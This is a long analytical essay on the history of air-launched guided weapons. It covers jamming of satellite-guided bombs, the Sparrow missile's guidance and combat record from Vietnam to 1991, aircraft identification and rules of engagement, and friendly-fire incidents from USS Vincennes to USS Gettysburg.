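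Russian crews had the same problem. They drop large numbers of old bombs fitted with wings and satellite guidance, and Ukrainian jamming sent many of them off course during 2025. Russian manufacturers responded by adding more and more elements to their antennas, which can reject signals from a jammer's direction while still receiving those from the satellites. American suppliers have relied on encrypted signals that are harder to imitate. When the US government approved the sale of 3,350 new air-launched missiles to Ukraine in August 2025, the package included a protected GPS receiver for each.

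In 2024 the US Air Force also ordered seekers that let a JDAM-ER home on the jammer itself. Such a bomb can go to whatever is transmitting, not only to a place that a person has specified. The people who launch it then know only what kind of target it will go to.

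## Radar-guided missiles that need the launching aircraft

An aircraft in flight covers a few hundred metres every second, so a missile has to follow it rather than fly to fixed coordinates as a JDAM does. The AIM-7 Sparrow, the main American radar-guided air-to-air missile from the late 1950s until the 1990s, does this much as a laser-guided bomb does. The fighter's radar illuminates the target, and the missile steers towards the echo. Engineers call this semi-active radar homing. The missile needs no radar transmitter of its own, but the fighter's crew must keep their radar on the target until the missile arrives.

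Watts traces the Sparrow missile to the US Navy's fear for its aircraft carriers. Off Okinawa in 1945, American radar ships detected almost every approaching Japanese aircraft, but the fleet often had too few fighters to stop them, and the attackers hit about 290 ships. From 1949 the US Air Force also worried about atomic-armed Soviet bombers, which might come at night or in cloud, when a pilot could not see to aim a gun.

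The first Sparrow followed a beam tied to an optical sight, which was little use in bad weather. The second was to carry its own radar, but the Navy never got it to work. The third used semi-active homing, was 12 feet long and weighed about 500 pounds. According to *Freedoms Flying Snake*, the Navy's aeronautics bureau reasoned that if fighters had to carry such a large missile, it should at least be able to hit a large bomber flying straight from as far away as possible. When the two-seat F-4 Phantom joined Navy squadrons in the early 1960s, it had no built-in gun, and Sparrows were its only armament.

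### A Sparrow shot, step by step

The F-4's radar had a 32-inch dish in the nose that swept back and forth to scan the sky ahead. The man in the back seat watched the display for echoes. *Trends in Air-to-Air Combat* (Stillion, 2015) puts the range of the best fighter radars of the mid-1960s at about 15 nautical miles, within a cone of some 110 degrees in front of the aircraft.

When the back-seater saw a promising echo, he moved a marker over it and locked the radar onto it. The dish stopped sweeping and followed that one aircraft. The radar now measured the aircraft's distance, direction and closing speed, but no longer showed the crew anything else.

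A computer then worked out whether the target was inside the missile's envelope, the set of distances and angles from which the missile could reach it. The pilot turned the aircraft to centre a steering dot on his display, then squeezed the trigger. The missile dropped from its recess under the fuselage and its motor lit.

From then on the radar beamed a continuous signal at the target. A receiver in the missile's nose picked up the echo and measured its direction, while an aerial at the back picked up the fighter's signal directly. The missile compared the frequencies of the two signals to find the closing speed, because an echo from an approaching object returns at a slightly higher frequency. It used these measurements to steer itself. A proximity fuze set off the warhead when the missile came near the target. The Air Force's early Falcon missile had no such fuze, so it had to hit the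 aircraft to do any damage.

The missile thus steered and detonated itself, but the crew now had to illuminate the target with radar. Suppose an F-4 fires at a MiG ten nautical miles ahead, the missile closes on the MiG at 1,000 metres per second, and the two aircraft approach each other at 1,000 knots. The missile takes about 18 seconds to arrive, and by then the aircraft are five nautical miles closer together, often close enough for the pilots to see each other. The F-4 can turn partly aside during this time because its radar dish swivels, but it cannot turn around and leave.

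If the radar loses the target, the missile has nothing to follow. A crew that realises its mistake in time can therefore call off the attack by breaking the lock, just as a laser operator can steer a bomb away. But the missile also follows the radar if its lock moves to the wrong aircraft. On 11 May 1972 an F-4 flew ahead of its formation to identify an aircraft by eye. It was a MiG, and another F-4 fired a Sparrow at it. The radar's lock then jumped from the MiG to the F-4 in front, and Watts reports that the missile is believed to have shot that F-4 down.

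Illumination also warns the target. A searching radar sweeps past an aircraft every few seconds, but a radar that has locked on points at it constantly, and a warning receiver in the target's cockpit can detect the change. *Promise and Reality* (Higby, 2005), a critical paper from the US Air Force's Air War College, lists this loss of surprise as one of the Sparrow's three main shortcomings, along with unreliability and the need to keep the fighter's nose towards the target. A pilot who knows a missile is coming can turn hard to break the radar's lock or out-turn the missile. Watts writes that American crews who spotted a North Vietnamese missile early could usually make it miss.

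### Proportional navigation

A missile should head for where its target will be. If it always pointed straight at the target, it would end up chasing it from behind, turning harder and harder as it got close. Sailors know that if another ship gets nearer while its compass bearing stays the same, the two ships will collide. Similarly, a missile is on a collision course when the line of sight, the imaginary line from the missile to the target, does not rotate.

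Proportional navigation makes the missile turn in proportion to any rotation it measures:

a = N × Vc × rate of turn of the line of sight

Here a is the missile's sideways acceleration, Vc is the closing speed, and N is a constant the designers choose, usually between 3 and 5. The rate of turn is in radians per second (a radian is about 57 degrees).

If N = 4, the closing speed is 1,000 metres per second and the line of sight turns at 0.01 radians (just over half a degree) per second, the missile must accelerate sideways at 4 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 40 metres per second squared, about four times the acceleration of gravity (4 g). A target 5 kilometres away is then moving sideways relative to the missile at 5,000 × 0.01 = 50 metres per second. The missile would take five seconds to cover that distance at the closing speed, so if it flew straight on it would miss by 250 metres.

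As the missile turns, the line of sight rotates more slowly, so the missile turns less sharply. Against a target that flies straight, with N = 4 and no delay in the controls, the rotation rate falls to a quarter halfway through the remaining flight, and the missile then needs only 1 g. This method doesn't require predicting where the target is going or calculating a meeting point.

When a target keeps turning, the line of sight keeps rotating. In the same ideal case, the missile eventually needs twice the target's acceleration, so it must pull 10 g to hit a fighter in a 5 g turn. Any delay in the seeker or the fins raises this requirement further. Missiles designed to shoot down bombers rarely had to turn this hard.

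### Vietnam, 1965–1973

Tests before the war had implied that 71 per cent of Sparrows would succeed, according to Stillion. In Southeast Asia, American crews made 612 attempts to fire one and shot down 56 aircraft, a kill probability of 9.2 per cent per attempt. Only two of these kills were beyond visual range, mainly because crews could rarely be sure that an unseen aircraft was an enemy.

Part of the trouble was that the F-4's designers had built its radar to find a bomber at 40,000 feet. A MiG-17 was only 31 feet long and often flew low, where echoes from the ground masked its own. North Vietnamese pilots learned that they could prevent an effective Sparrow shot by staying low. *All the Missiles Work* (Fino, 2015) describes a mission near Hanoi on 14 May 1967 in which controllers had warned the escorting F-4 crews of MiGs. The crews were searching with their radars, but the pilot of an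 F-105 bomber found the MiGs when he saw them pass underneath him and called them out.

Crews also fired when the missile had no chance of hitting. Of the 331 attempts between 1965 and 1968, more than a third were outside the missile's envelope. In a hard-turning fight, the Sparrow's minimum and maximum ranges could be as little as 500 feet apart, and a fighter gaining on its target at 200 knots covers that distance in a second and a half. Most F-4 crews had practised only against other F-4s, which were much larger than MiGs and turned less tightly.

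The Sparrow missile often failed. Its electronics used vacuum tubes and hand-soldered joints, which were damaged by storage, transport and, on carriers, catapult launches and abrupt landings. Watts cites an estimate that about 66 per cent of the Sparrows fired between 1971 and 1973 malfunctioned.

These figures suggest that unreliability mattered more than bad shooting. If no shots from outside the envelope scored in 1965–68, the 26 kills came from at most about 220 shots inside it, which is still only 12 per cent. In 1971–73, 281 attempts produced 30 kills. If two-thirds of the missiles malfunctioned, about 95 worked, and nearly a third of those brought down an aircraft. This division between malfunctions and bad shooting is rough, because a missile that goes astray after a poor shot can look like a faulty one.

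Crews who distrusted the missile fired two or even four at the same MiG. Four missiles with a kill probability of 9.2 per cent each would have about a 32 per cent chance of destroying it if their failures were independent. They were not, because a radar that lost its lock wasted all four. Firing several missiles at one target also lowered the published kill probability, since they could destroy only one aircraft between them.

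Air Force leaders were slow to accept these results. According to Fino's study, they kept insisting that the missiles worked despite repeated failures in combat. The study credits a few relatively junior officers with getting a cannon mounted under the F-4 in 1967.

### The Ault report

The Navy investigated its missiles more thoroughly. From October 1967 to October 1968, its F-4s shot down three MiGs for six losses. Partway through this period, the Chief of Naval Operations had Captain Frank Ault examine how the Navy bought, stored, maintained and fired air-to-air missiles, and find ways to at least triple its performance.

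The result was Naval Air Systems Command's *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (1969), usually known as the Ault report. It put the chance of a kill at about one in ten for each attempt to fire an air-to-air missile of any type, across both services. Earlier studies had each covered one stage, such as testing or training, and had repeated the same recommendations with little effect. Ault's five teams followed the missile from the factory through the depots and the carrier to the cockpit, and then to the repair shop. In August 1968 more than 200 people from industry and the armed forces met at a missile centre in California and listed just over 200 problems. During the review, Navy crews fired another twelve Sparrows in combat without a kill.

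According to Watts's summary, Ault found that contractors did the minimum their specifications required. Depots handled the missiles like ordinary bombs, although they needed the kind of maintenance that aircraft get. On the carriers, missiles were dented and scraped, and they went into the air without adequate tests. Some crews had never fired a missile before combat. Nobody had verified the envelope for hard-turning fights or planned for missile overhauls. An F-4 closer to its target than its missiles' minimum range had no gun to use instead.

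The report made 242 recommendations, estimated to cost up to half a billion dollars. The best-known led to the Navy Fighter Weapons School, or Topgun, where crews fought against small aircraft that resembled MiGs. Its first class graduated in April 1969, and by mid-1972 more than 200 graduates had returned to their squadrons. Ault also recommended a practice range with instruments that recorded each fight, so crews could see afterwards whether a shot would have worked. The first such range was not ready when the air war over North Vietnam resumed in 1972.

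From January 1972 to January 1973, Navy fighter squadrons shot down 24 MiGs for two losses. Watts gives Topgun most of the credit, which seems fair, but the Sparrow had almost no part in the improvement. The heat-seeking Sidewinder made 23 of the kills and the Sparrow made one. After Ault's review, the Navy's F-4 crews had largely given up on the Sparrow. The Air Force kept using it, since it flew from airfields in Thailand and could look after its missiles better. Across both services, the Sparrow's kill probability rose only from 7.9 per cent in 1965–68 to 10.7 per cent in 1971–73.

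### The AIM-7M in 1991

The services replaced the electronics after the war. The AIM-7F, a mid-1970s Sparrow, used solid-state circuits, which were more reliable than vacuum tubes. It also had a longer-burning motor and a larger warhead. The new F-15 fighter carried a radar that sorted echoes by speed, so it could distinguish a low-flying aircraft from the ground behind it. The radar needed digital processing that no fighter could have carried when engineers designed the F-4. In the 1980s, the AIM-7M added a seeker that worked better against jamming and low-flying targets.

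American and allied pilots fired the AIM-7M in the 1991 Gulf War. Published kill probabilities for it range from about 30 to about 60 per cent. All the counts below come from Watts and use the same kills, but they differ in how they determine the number of missiles fired.

| Missiles counted as shots | Shots | Kills | Kill probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All coalition Sparrows in the supply records | 88 | 26 | 29.5% |
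| F-15C Sparrows in the supply records | 67 | 24 | 35.8% |
| Sparrows in the US air headquarters' daily combat reports | 43 | 24 (F-15Cs only) | 55.8% |
| F-15C Sparrows in fights that ended in a kill | 40 | 24 | 60.0% |
| All coalition Sparrows in fights that ended in a kill | 42 | 26 | 61.9% |

The supply records probably make the missile look worse than it was. They count every missile that left the stocks, which may include some ruined by sand or rough handling and some fired after the war. Counting only the fights that ended in a kill makes the missile look better than it was, because it leaves out every fight in which all the missiles missed. Watts mentions an F-15 pilot who saw two others fire at some MiG-23s on a day when they scored no kill, so any Sparrows they fired are missing from the 42.

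Watts prefers the higher figures, and the daily combat reports support them for the F-15C. The reports should include every missile that the F-15Cs fired, and they list only three more than were fired in the fights that ended in a kill. They do not support the higher figures for the Navy and Marine Corps in the same way. Higby counts 21 Sparrow shots and one kill by Navy and Marine pilots. If all 21 were real shots, the coalition fired about 64 Sparrows for its 26 kills, a kill rate of roughly 41 per cent. Even the lowest rate in the table is three times the rate in Vietnam.

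Higby and Stillion also count differently from Watts. For 1991, Higby counts 24 kills from the same 88 missiles, or 27 per cent. Stillion counts 34 hits from 67 Air Force missiles, or 51 per cent, but not every hit was a kill, since a second missile sometimes flew into the fireball left by the first. For Vietnam, Higby counts 321 attempts in 1965–68 and 276 in 1971–73, a total fifteen lower than Watts's. Stillion counts 340 and 272, which gives the same total as Watts, so Stillion and Watts differ only on which period some shots belong to. All three count 56 kills. The 1991 records also contain mistakes. Higby points out that the Air Force's official survey of the war has one F-15C firing five Sparrows at a MiG-23, although an F-15C could carry only four.

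F-15C pilots had also trained for years in realistic mock combat, partly because of Ault's report, and AWACS crews told them where the Iraqi aircraft were. The AIM-7M still needed the fighter's radar until impact, but Iraqi pilots seldom took advantage of this. Higby writes that they did not evade when a radar locked on to them, either because they were poorly trained or because their warning receivers did not work.

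### Were radar missiles worth their cost?

Higby argues that the Cold War investment in radar-guided missiles was unjustified. They accounted for 73 of 528 kills, or 14 per cent, in the four Cold War conflicts where American or Israeli fighters used them. Guns accounted for 27 per cent and heat-seeking missiles for 58. In 1991 a radar-guided AIM-7M Sparrow cost $225,700 and a heat-seeking Sidewinder $70,600. By Higby's count, F-15Cs fired 67 Sparrows for 23 kills and 12 Sidewinders for eight, an average of about $657,000 in missiles per Sparrow kill and $106,000 per Sidewinder kill. Watts's count of 40 Sparrow shots and 24 kills lowers the Sparrow figure to about $376,000, still about three and a half times the Sidewinder figure.

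The missile also made the aircraft more expensive, because a powerful radar needs a large dish, which needs a large nose and usually two engines. In 1980 an F-4E cost $2,733 per flying hour to operate and maintain, compared with $940 for the small F-5E, which had no radar-guided missiles. Higby accepts that the Sparrow did well in 1991 but says this came 25 years late, and attributes it largely to AWACS and a weak enemy. In January 1999 American F-15s fired three Sparrows and a newer AIM-120 at two Iraqi MiG-25s, and all four missiles missed.

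Watts, who flew F-4s over North Vietnam, agrees that the early Sparrow performed badly. He defends the decision to persist with it because, apart from a nuclear rocket, the services had no other way to stop a bomber in cloud or darkness from beyond the reach of its defences. He also uses the naval historian Wayne Hughes's argument that a complex weapon takes three or four generations to reach its potential, and that its users must practise with it in the meantime. The Sparrow fits this pattern, as it made 29 per cent of American air-to-air kills in Southeast Asia and 68 per cent of the coalition's in 1991.

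Higby's table of kills is a poor measure of the Sparrow, which the Navy and Air Force bought mainly to stop Soviet bomber attacks that never happened. The table also omits the missile's effect on enemy pilots. Stillion writes that the North Vietnamese changed their tactics because F-4s could fire from long range, and that they became less effective as a result. Higby's own figures for Israel are better than his argument suggests. In the wars of 1973 and 1982, 17 of the 35 Sparrows fired brought down an aircraft, though Watts takes the small number of shots as a sign that Israeli pilots did not trust the missile.

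Watts's account also has a gap, because the electronics that rescued the Sparrow came from outside its programme. Bell Telephone's laboratory invented the transistor, and by the mid-1960s integrated circuits were already important in the Apollo spacecraft and in ballistic missiles. In principle the services could have stopped buying Sparrows in 1968 and resumed when better parts were available. But they would have learned much less about storing, testing and firing such missiles, since Ault's teams found most of the problems in those areas by studying a weapon in daily use.

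That was a good reason to keep developing the Sparrow and training with it, but it did not justify buying roughly 25,000 of the models that failed in Vietnam, at about $125,000 each, or sending the F-4 to war without a gun.

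## Deciding that an unseen aircraft is an enemy

In theory, an F-4 crew could fire a Sparrow at a bomber more than 20 nautical miles ahead. Over North Vietnam, crews nearly always closed in and waited to fire until they could see the target. They did so partly because of the missile's faults and partly because, on a typical day, a few MiGs flew among hundreds of American aircraft. A crew that fired at an unseen radar echo had a good chance of shooting down a friendly aircraft.

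Higby uses the common limit of five nautical miles for visual range and counts how often American and Israeli crews fired radar-guided missiles from beyond it during the Cold War.

| Conflict | Radar-guided missiles fired | Fired beyond visual range | Kills beyond visual range |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Vietnam, 1965–68 | 321 | 33 | 0 |
| United States, Vietnam, 1971–73 | 276 | 28 | 2 |
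| Israel, 1973 | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| Israel, 1982 | 23 | 5 | 1 |

Higby reports four kills from 61 shots, or 6.6 per cent, but 61 is the sum of only the two American rows. Including the nine Israeli shots raises the total to 70 and lowers the kill probability to 5.7 per cent.

Most of the four kills are also open to question. Higby mentions a slight possibility that one of the two in Vietnam was an American F-4E. Israel does not claim its 1973 kill as beyond visual range, and Watts notes that the Israeli Air Force denied taking any such shots in 1982.

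Crews therefore fired only about one radar-guided missile in nine at long range, although the missile was meant for long range. Higby and Watts both attribute this mainly to the fear of hitting friends. Difficulty identifying aircraft does not explain why the missiles missed, however. American crews scored with 2 of their 61 long-range shots (3 per cent) and with 54 of their 536 other shots (10 per cent). Better identification would have given them many more chances to shoot, but most of those shots would have missed with this missile.

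### Going to look

The obvious way to identify an aircraft is to fly close enough to see it, but this gives up most of the missile's range. Stillion explains that only the central two degrees of a person's vision are sharp enough to pick out a distant aircraft. A patch of sky 90 degrees wide and 20 degrees high contains 450 areas of that size, so a single glance has about a 1-in-450 chance of finding a fighter seven nautical miles away. Pilots who do not know where to look rarely see another aircraft beyond two or three miles.

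A radar lock shows the pilot where to look, and in good conditions he may then see a fighter at ten miles or more, though only as a dot. If two fighters approach each other at a combined speed of 1,000 knots, they cover the last two miles in seven seconds, during which the pilot has to recognise the shape and decide whether to fire.

### Asking by radio

Identification friend or foe (IFF) checks by radio, rather than by sight, whether an aircraft is friendly. An interrogator sends a coded signal, and a transponder in any friendly aircraft that receives it automatically sends back a coded reply. Military sets have several modes. Some use plain number codes, including one that airliners also use for air traffic control, and others are encrypted.

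Nearly all combat aircraft carried identification friend or foe (IFF) systems by the mid-1960s, but Stillion calls the name a misnomer because the system can only identify friends. An aircraft that does not send the right reply may be an enemy, but it may also be a friend with a broken transponder, battle damage or the wrong code loaded by its ground crew. Or it could be an airliner that answers only in the civil mode.

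How much silence proves depends on how many friends and enemies are flying. Stillion illustrates this with the first day of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, when coalition aircraft flew more than 1,300 combat missions into Iraqi airspace and the Iraqis flew just over 100 fighter sorties. He assumes that IFF works throughout 95 per cent of the coalition's missions. If no Iraqi aircraft replies correctly, then:

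silent friends = 1,300 × 0.05 = 65

silent enemies = 100

chance that a silent aircraft is friendly = 65 ÷ (65 + 100) = 39 per cent

Stillion puts the number of failures at about 75, which is too high for his own assumptions, but this raises the chance that a silent aircraft is friendly only to 43 per cent. Four days later the coalition flew almost 800 sorties and the Iraqis 25. With 40 silent friendly aircraft and 25 enemies, the chance rises to 62 per cent. The transponders are as reliable as before, but fewer of the silent aircraft are enemies. For the chance to be 1 per cent on the first day, fewer than one transponder in a thousand could fail.

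The calculation treats every sortie as equally likely to cross a fighter's path, but pilots usually know more than that. In 1999, for instance, Hwang knew that no friendly offensive missions were flying where his contact had come from. The calculation still shows why commanders asked for a second source of evidence. If another sensor correctly recognises 90 per cent of enemies and mistakes 2 per cent of friends for enemies, then on the first day about 1.3 of the 65 silent friends and 90 of the 100 Iraqis would fail both checks. The chance that such an aircraft is friendly drops to 1.4 per cent, provided the two checks make their errors independently.

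### Finding positive evidence of an enemy

The US Air Force's first good source of such evidence was the enemy's IFF. In the Six-Day War of 1967, Israel recovered Soviet transponders from MiGs it had shot down. American engineers used them to develop Combat Tree, a device that Air Force F-4Ds carried by 1971. In passive mode, it picked up the replies that MiGs sent to their own ground radars. In active mode, it sent the Soviet interrogation signal to make the MiG's transponder reply. Combat Tree could identify a MiG 60 nautical miles away, about three times as far as the F-4's radar could detect one.

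The device worked only while the MiG's transponder was on. A pilot who suspected that the Americans were reading his transponder could switch it off, but then his own side's missile crews might no longer recognise him. The device was also scarce. By Watts's count, the wing at Udorn in Thailand had about eight aircraft with it in 1972. Larger American radar aircraft had been able to track MiG transponders from more than 175 miles away since 1967, but in 1968 fighter crews patrolling over North Vietnam still did not receive this information.

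A second device, TISEO, let the crew see farther. It was a stabilised telescope with a television camera, mounted on the left wing of later F-4Es, and it could point wherever the radar was pointing. The man in the back seat saw the picture on his radar screen. According to Stillion, this crewman could identify a large aircraft at 50 to 80 miles and a fighter at ten or more. Cloud and haze still blocked the view, and he had to recognise the type of aircraft from a small image.

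The F-15 introduced a way of recognising aircraft from their radar echoes. When a radar beam hits a jet from the front, part of it goes down the air intake and bounces off the engine's spinning compressor blades. The moving blades shift the frequency of the echo slightly. If a ring of 30 blades turns 100 times a second, a blade passes any given point 3,000 times a second, and the echo contains faint extra signals spaced 3,000 hertz apart. The radar's computer compares this pattern with a library of known engines to identify the aircraft type. Engineers call this non-cooperative target recognition because it doesn't require a reply from the target.

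The method works only if the radar can detect the engine's blades, so it can fail if the target flies across the beam or has a curved intake that hides its engine. The engine must also be in the library. Even a correct match identifies only the type of aircraft, not its owner, which mattered in 1991 because Iraq, France and Qatar all flew the French Mirage F1. Engineers had tried to do something similar with the F-4's radar in the late 1960s, with little success. Watts dates the mature version to upgraded F-15Cs that were ready just in time for the Gulf War.

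The last method was to watch where an aircraft came from. Ground radar cannot detect distant low-flying aircraft because the earth curves away beneath its beam. Stillion calculates that a radar with an antenna ten metres high cannot detect an aircraft flying at 500 feet beyond 28 nautical miles. The E-3, the American AWACS aircraft, could detect low-flying aircraft at about 225 miles. In 1991, E-3 crews on three orbits over Saudi Arabia and one over Turkey could see aircraft on their take-off runs at about three-quarters of Iraq's air bases. If they watched an aircraft leave an Iraqi base, they could report it as Iraqi for as long as they kept track of it.

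This took considerable human work. An E-3 carried 13 to 19 controllers and other specialists, and its radios let them support several groups of fighters at once. Its predecessor over Vietnam, the EC-121, generally carried a mission crew of only five and could not reliably pass what the crew learned to the fighters. Identifying an aircraft as an enemy because it took off from an enemy airfield is also unreliable where military and civil aircraft share the airport.

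### Rules of engagement over Vietnam

Rules of engagement are a commander's orders on when forces may fire. Over Vietnam, they depended on what crews could identify. For much of the war, Navy F-4 crews could not fire beyond visual range unless two independent sources had confirmed the target as hostile or a control agency had directed the shot. This agency was usually Red Crown, a radar ship in the Gulf of Tonkin.

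The Air Force's order for 1966 to 1968 looks more permissive. It let crews presume that enemy fighters meant to attack, and required a visual check only when the "possibility exists that the aircraft is either friendly or non-military". Over North Vietnam that possibility nearly always existed, so a cautious crew could read the order as a ban on firing without a visual check.

Experience made crews cautious. Watts recalls a mission by his own squadron on which the lead F-4 had a full radar lock and a control agency had declared the target hostile. The pilot insisted on seeing the target before he fired, which prevented an attack on what turned out to be a group of Navy F-4s.

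In 1972 the Air Force relaxed its rules for the few crews with Combat Tree, because they could now recognise both friends and enemies. Even then, only a handful of experienced crews at Udorn tried to use the Sparrow at long range. The Navy did not try, since it had largely given up on the missile.

### Rules of engagement in 1991

The coalition's rules for the Gulf War also required strong evidence, but this time crews could often get it. According to Stillion, a pilot could fire at any aircraft that an E-3 crew had declared hostile, without identifying it himself. Otherwise, he needed two independent sources to identify it. Only the F-15C carried both an IFF interrogator and engine-blade recognition, so only its pilots could meet that requirement alone. Higby describes a stricter rule, under which only F-15Cs could fire beyond visual range, and only after someone had established that no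 friendly aircraft were nearby.

In practice, controllers identified most of the targets. Stillion finds that in 27 of the 33 engagements with fixed-wing aircraft, they located and identified the target before the fighters detected it, when it was on average more than 70 nautical miles away. In the engagements beyond visual range, the fighters' radars detected the target at an average of 42 miles, and the pilots fired at ten. The pilots could use the time between detecting the target and firing to get into position instead of identifying it.

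The rules could also stop a pilot from firing at a real enemy. The coalition's only loss in air combat was a Navy F/A-18, which an Iraqi MiG-25 apparently shot down on the first night. Michael Anderson, another pilot from the same squadron, later said that he had found the MiG and asked an AWACS crew to confirm it was hostile. The crew did not have it on their radar, so he held his fire.

### How many long-range kills in 1991?

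Higby counts "as many as 16" kills beyond visual range in the Gulf War, but considers only five certain. He starts with the 41 kills listed in the Air Force's official survey, then subtracts 24 in which pilots identified the target by eye and one in which the target flew into the ground before anyone identified it.

The survey also describes 16 kills as involving missiles that "were fired" beyond visual range. Higby objects that this wording does not show which missile made the kill, since a pilot might have fired from far away and missed, then closed in and hit with a second shot. Of the five kills that Higby accepts, one was recorded at 16 nautical miles, three at 13 and one at 8.5.

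Watts's figures imply that at least 13 of the 26 Sparrow kills came from beyond visual range. Pilots fired 42 Sparrows in the fights that ended in a kill, 29 of them from beyond visual range. Even if each of the other 13 destroyed an aircraft, the long-range shots must account for the remaining 13 kills. Stillion's count also fits a figure near 16. He classes 16 of the 33 fixed-wing engagements as beyond visual range, and finds that 22 of the 28 Sparrows fired in them hit the target or its debris.

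Watts and Stillion both draw on John Deur's interviews with the pilots, so neither independently confirms the other. The survey counts a kill as beyond visual range if the pilot did not identify the target by eye. At night he might fail to do so at three miles, so some of the 16 may be within the five-mile limit that Higby uses for the earlier wars. A reasonable estimate by the survey's definition is 13 to 16 kills beyond visual range, compared with at most four in the earlier wars Higby covers.

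The Sparrow itself had improved greatly by then, so the rise in kills is a poor measure of better identification. How often pilots chose to fire from long range is a better measure. American crews fired about 10 per cent of their radar-guided missiles from long range in Vietnam, and 69 per cent in the 1991 fights that ended in a kill. The second figure leaves out unsuccessful fights, which may distort it, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

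Higby's main reservation is that the method worked where the coalition needed it least. E-3s could stay on station day and night because the Iraqi Air Force had no real chance of driving them off. This is a fair warning about fighting a stronger enemy, but it does not make the identifications any less accurate. With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, the coalition's pilots had many chances to hit one, yet Stillion records no case in which they did.

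### The missing war

Higby writes that only four kills beyond visual range were documented before 1991. His count leaves out the Iran–Iraq War of 1980–88, for which he found no reliable data. It was the largest air war of the period, and Stillion's database lists 290 victories by the two sides. Iranian crews claim to have scored dozens of them with the long-range Phoenix missile. If only five of those claims were real kills from beyond visual range, Higby's total would more than double.

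The claims are difficult to check because they rest largely on interviews with the crews, and pilots often sincerely believe in kills that never happened. Between December 1950 and July 1951, American F-86 pilots in Korea claimed 45 victories over Soviet-flown MiG-15s, but Russian records later showed 19 losses. Higby's "four" is therefore best read as a figure for American and Israeli crews, and is weak evidence of how often others fired at aircraft they could not see.

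### Correct data, wrong reading: USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas. Iran's air force shared the airport with airlines. About seven minutes later the ship's captain, Will Rogers, had two missiles fired at the plane, killing all 290 people on board.

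The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, then the most advanced air defence system at sea. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, found from the ship's recordings that Aegis had tracked the airliner correctly. The aircraft was climbing steadily inside a civil air corridor and sending a civil IFF code. But members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them and gaining speed. One had also seen a military code that Iranian F-14s used. He had left his interrogator pointed at Bandar Abbas after the airliner moved away, so the code probably came from another aircraft on the ground there.

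Fogarty attributed the errors to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack, which led them to fit the data to what they already believed. The displays made this easier because the large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so someone had to read a series of numbers from a small display and work out whether they were rising. Rogers himself decided to fire, based on what his crew told him. The airliner did not answer repeated radio warnings, most of which went out on a military frequency it could not receive.

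### A close look, wrong answer: the Black Hawks

On 14 April 1994 two American F-15C pilots were patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq when their radars showed two slow, low contacts, which were US Army Black Hawk helicopters carrying 26 people, including officers from several allied countries. The pilots checked the contacts using IFF (identification friend or foe). In one mode the helicopters were sending a code meant for a different area, because nobody had told their crews to change it. In the encrypted mode the lead pilot briefly got a friendly reply, which then vanished. The AWACS crew had been following the helicopters earlier in the morning, but when the pilots reported the contacts, the crew did not warn them that the aircraft might be friendly.

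The lead pilot then went to look, as the crews over Vietnam had done. He made a fast pass above the helicopters and identified them as Hinds, a Soviet type that Iraq flew. The Black Hawks had fuel tanks on stub wings, which made them look more like Hinds, and the pilots had little training in recognising helicopters. His wingman made his own pass and radioed that he saw two helicopters. The leader took this as agreement, although the wingman had not positively identified them. Each pilot shot down one helicopter, killing everyone on board.

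The two visual checks were not independent in the sense the earlier calculation requires, because the wingman looked at the helicopters after hearing what they were supposed to be.

### A machine's answer accepted: Patriot in 2003

The Patriot, an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, classifies what its radar detects by features such as speed, height and path. On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado bomber as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The supposed missile appeared to be aimed at the battery, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

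The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the software's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered types from around the world rather than just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power. The battery also lacked the codes for one of the IFF modes and had poor communications with its headquarters. The inquiry noted that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and trust the system.

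Ten days later another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready as a precaution, and because the system was in automatic mode, it fired at once. If so, nobody separately decided to shoot.

The balance of friendly and enemy aircraft was far more lopsided in the 2003 Iraq war than in Stillion's example. Iraq's air force did not fly, so practically every aircraft over the battlefield was friendly. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, said in 2005 that the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties within reach of up to 60 Patriot units, so there may have been millions of encounters between aircraft and Patriot units. At an error rate of one in a million, three million encounters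 would still produce three errors.

Requiring a person to confirm the target might have saved the aircraft in 2003, if the person had had the time and information to doubt the machine. It would not have helped in 1988 or 1994, because people did confirm the target both times. In 1988 the machine's data were more accurate than the conclusion people reached.

### Recent cases

Faulty equipment and human error led the American cruiser USS *Gettysburg* to fire at two US Navy F/A-18Fs over the Red Sea shortly before two in the morning on 22 December 2024. The jets were returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman*. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* summarises the Navy's investigation. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile like those that the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, had been firing at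 the fleet. The jet's two airmen saw the cruiser's missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. A second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet.

The cruiser's IFF had failed repeatedly during the voyage, as had the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF was not working, which made silence misleading. If an interrogator cannot receive replies, every friendly aircraft seems silent, so silence is not evidence of an enemy. With the numbers from the first day in Iraq, 93 per cent of silent aircraft would then be friendly. The Navy later found IFF software problems across its surface ships.

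The investigators still held the captain responsible. They judged his decision wrong "when measured against the totality of information available" to him, and found that action at several levels could have prevented it. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had not taken part in planning that night's air operation. Some calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the Navy has a codeword, "Bittersweet", for a possible attack on friendly forces, but commanders saw the danger too late to use it. The Navy's official summary, quoted by Janes, lists among the causes a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", meaning that the captain's subordinates did not challenge him firmly enough.

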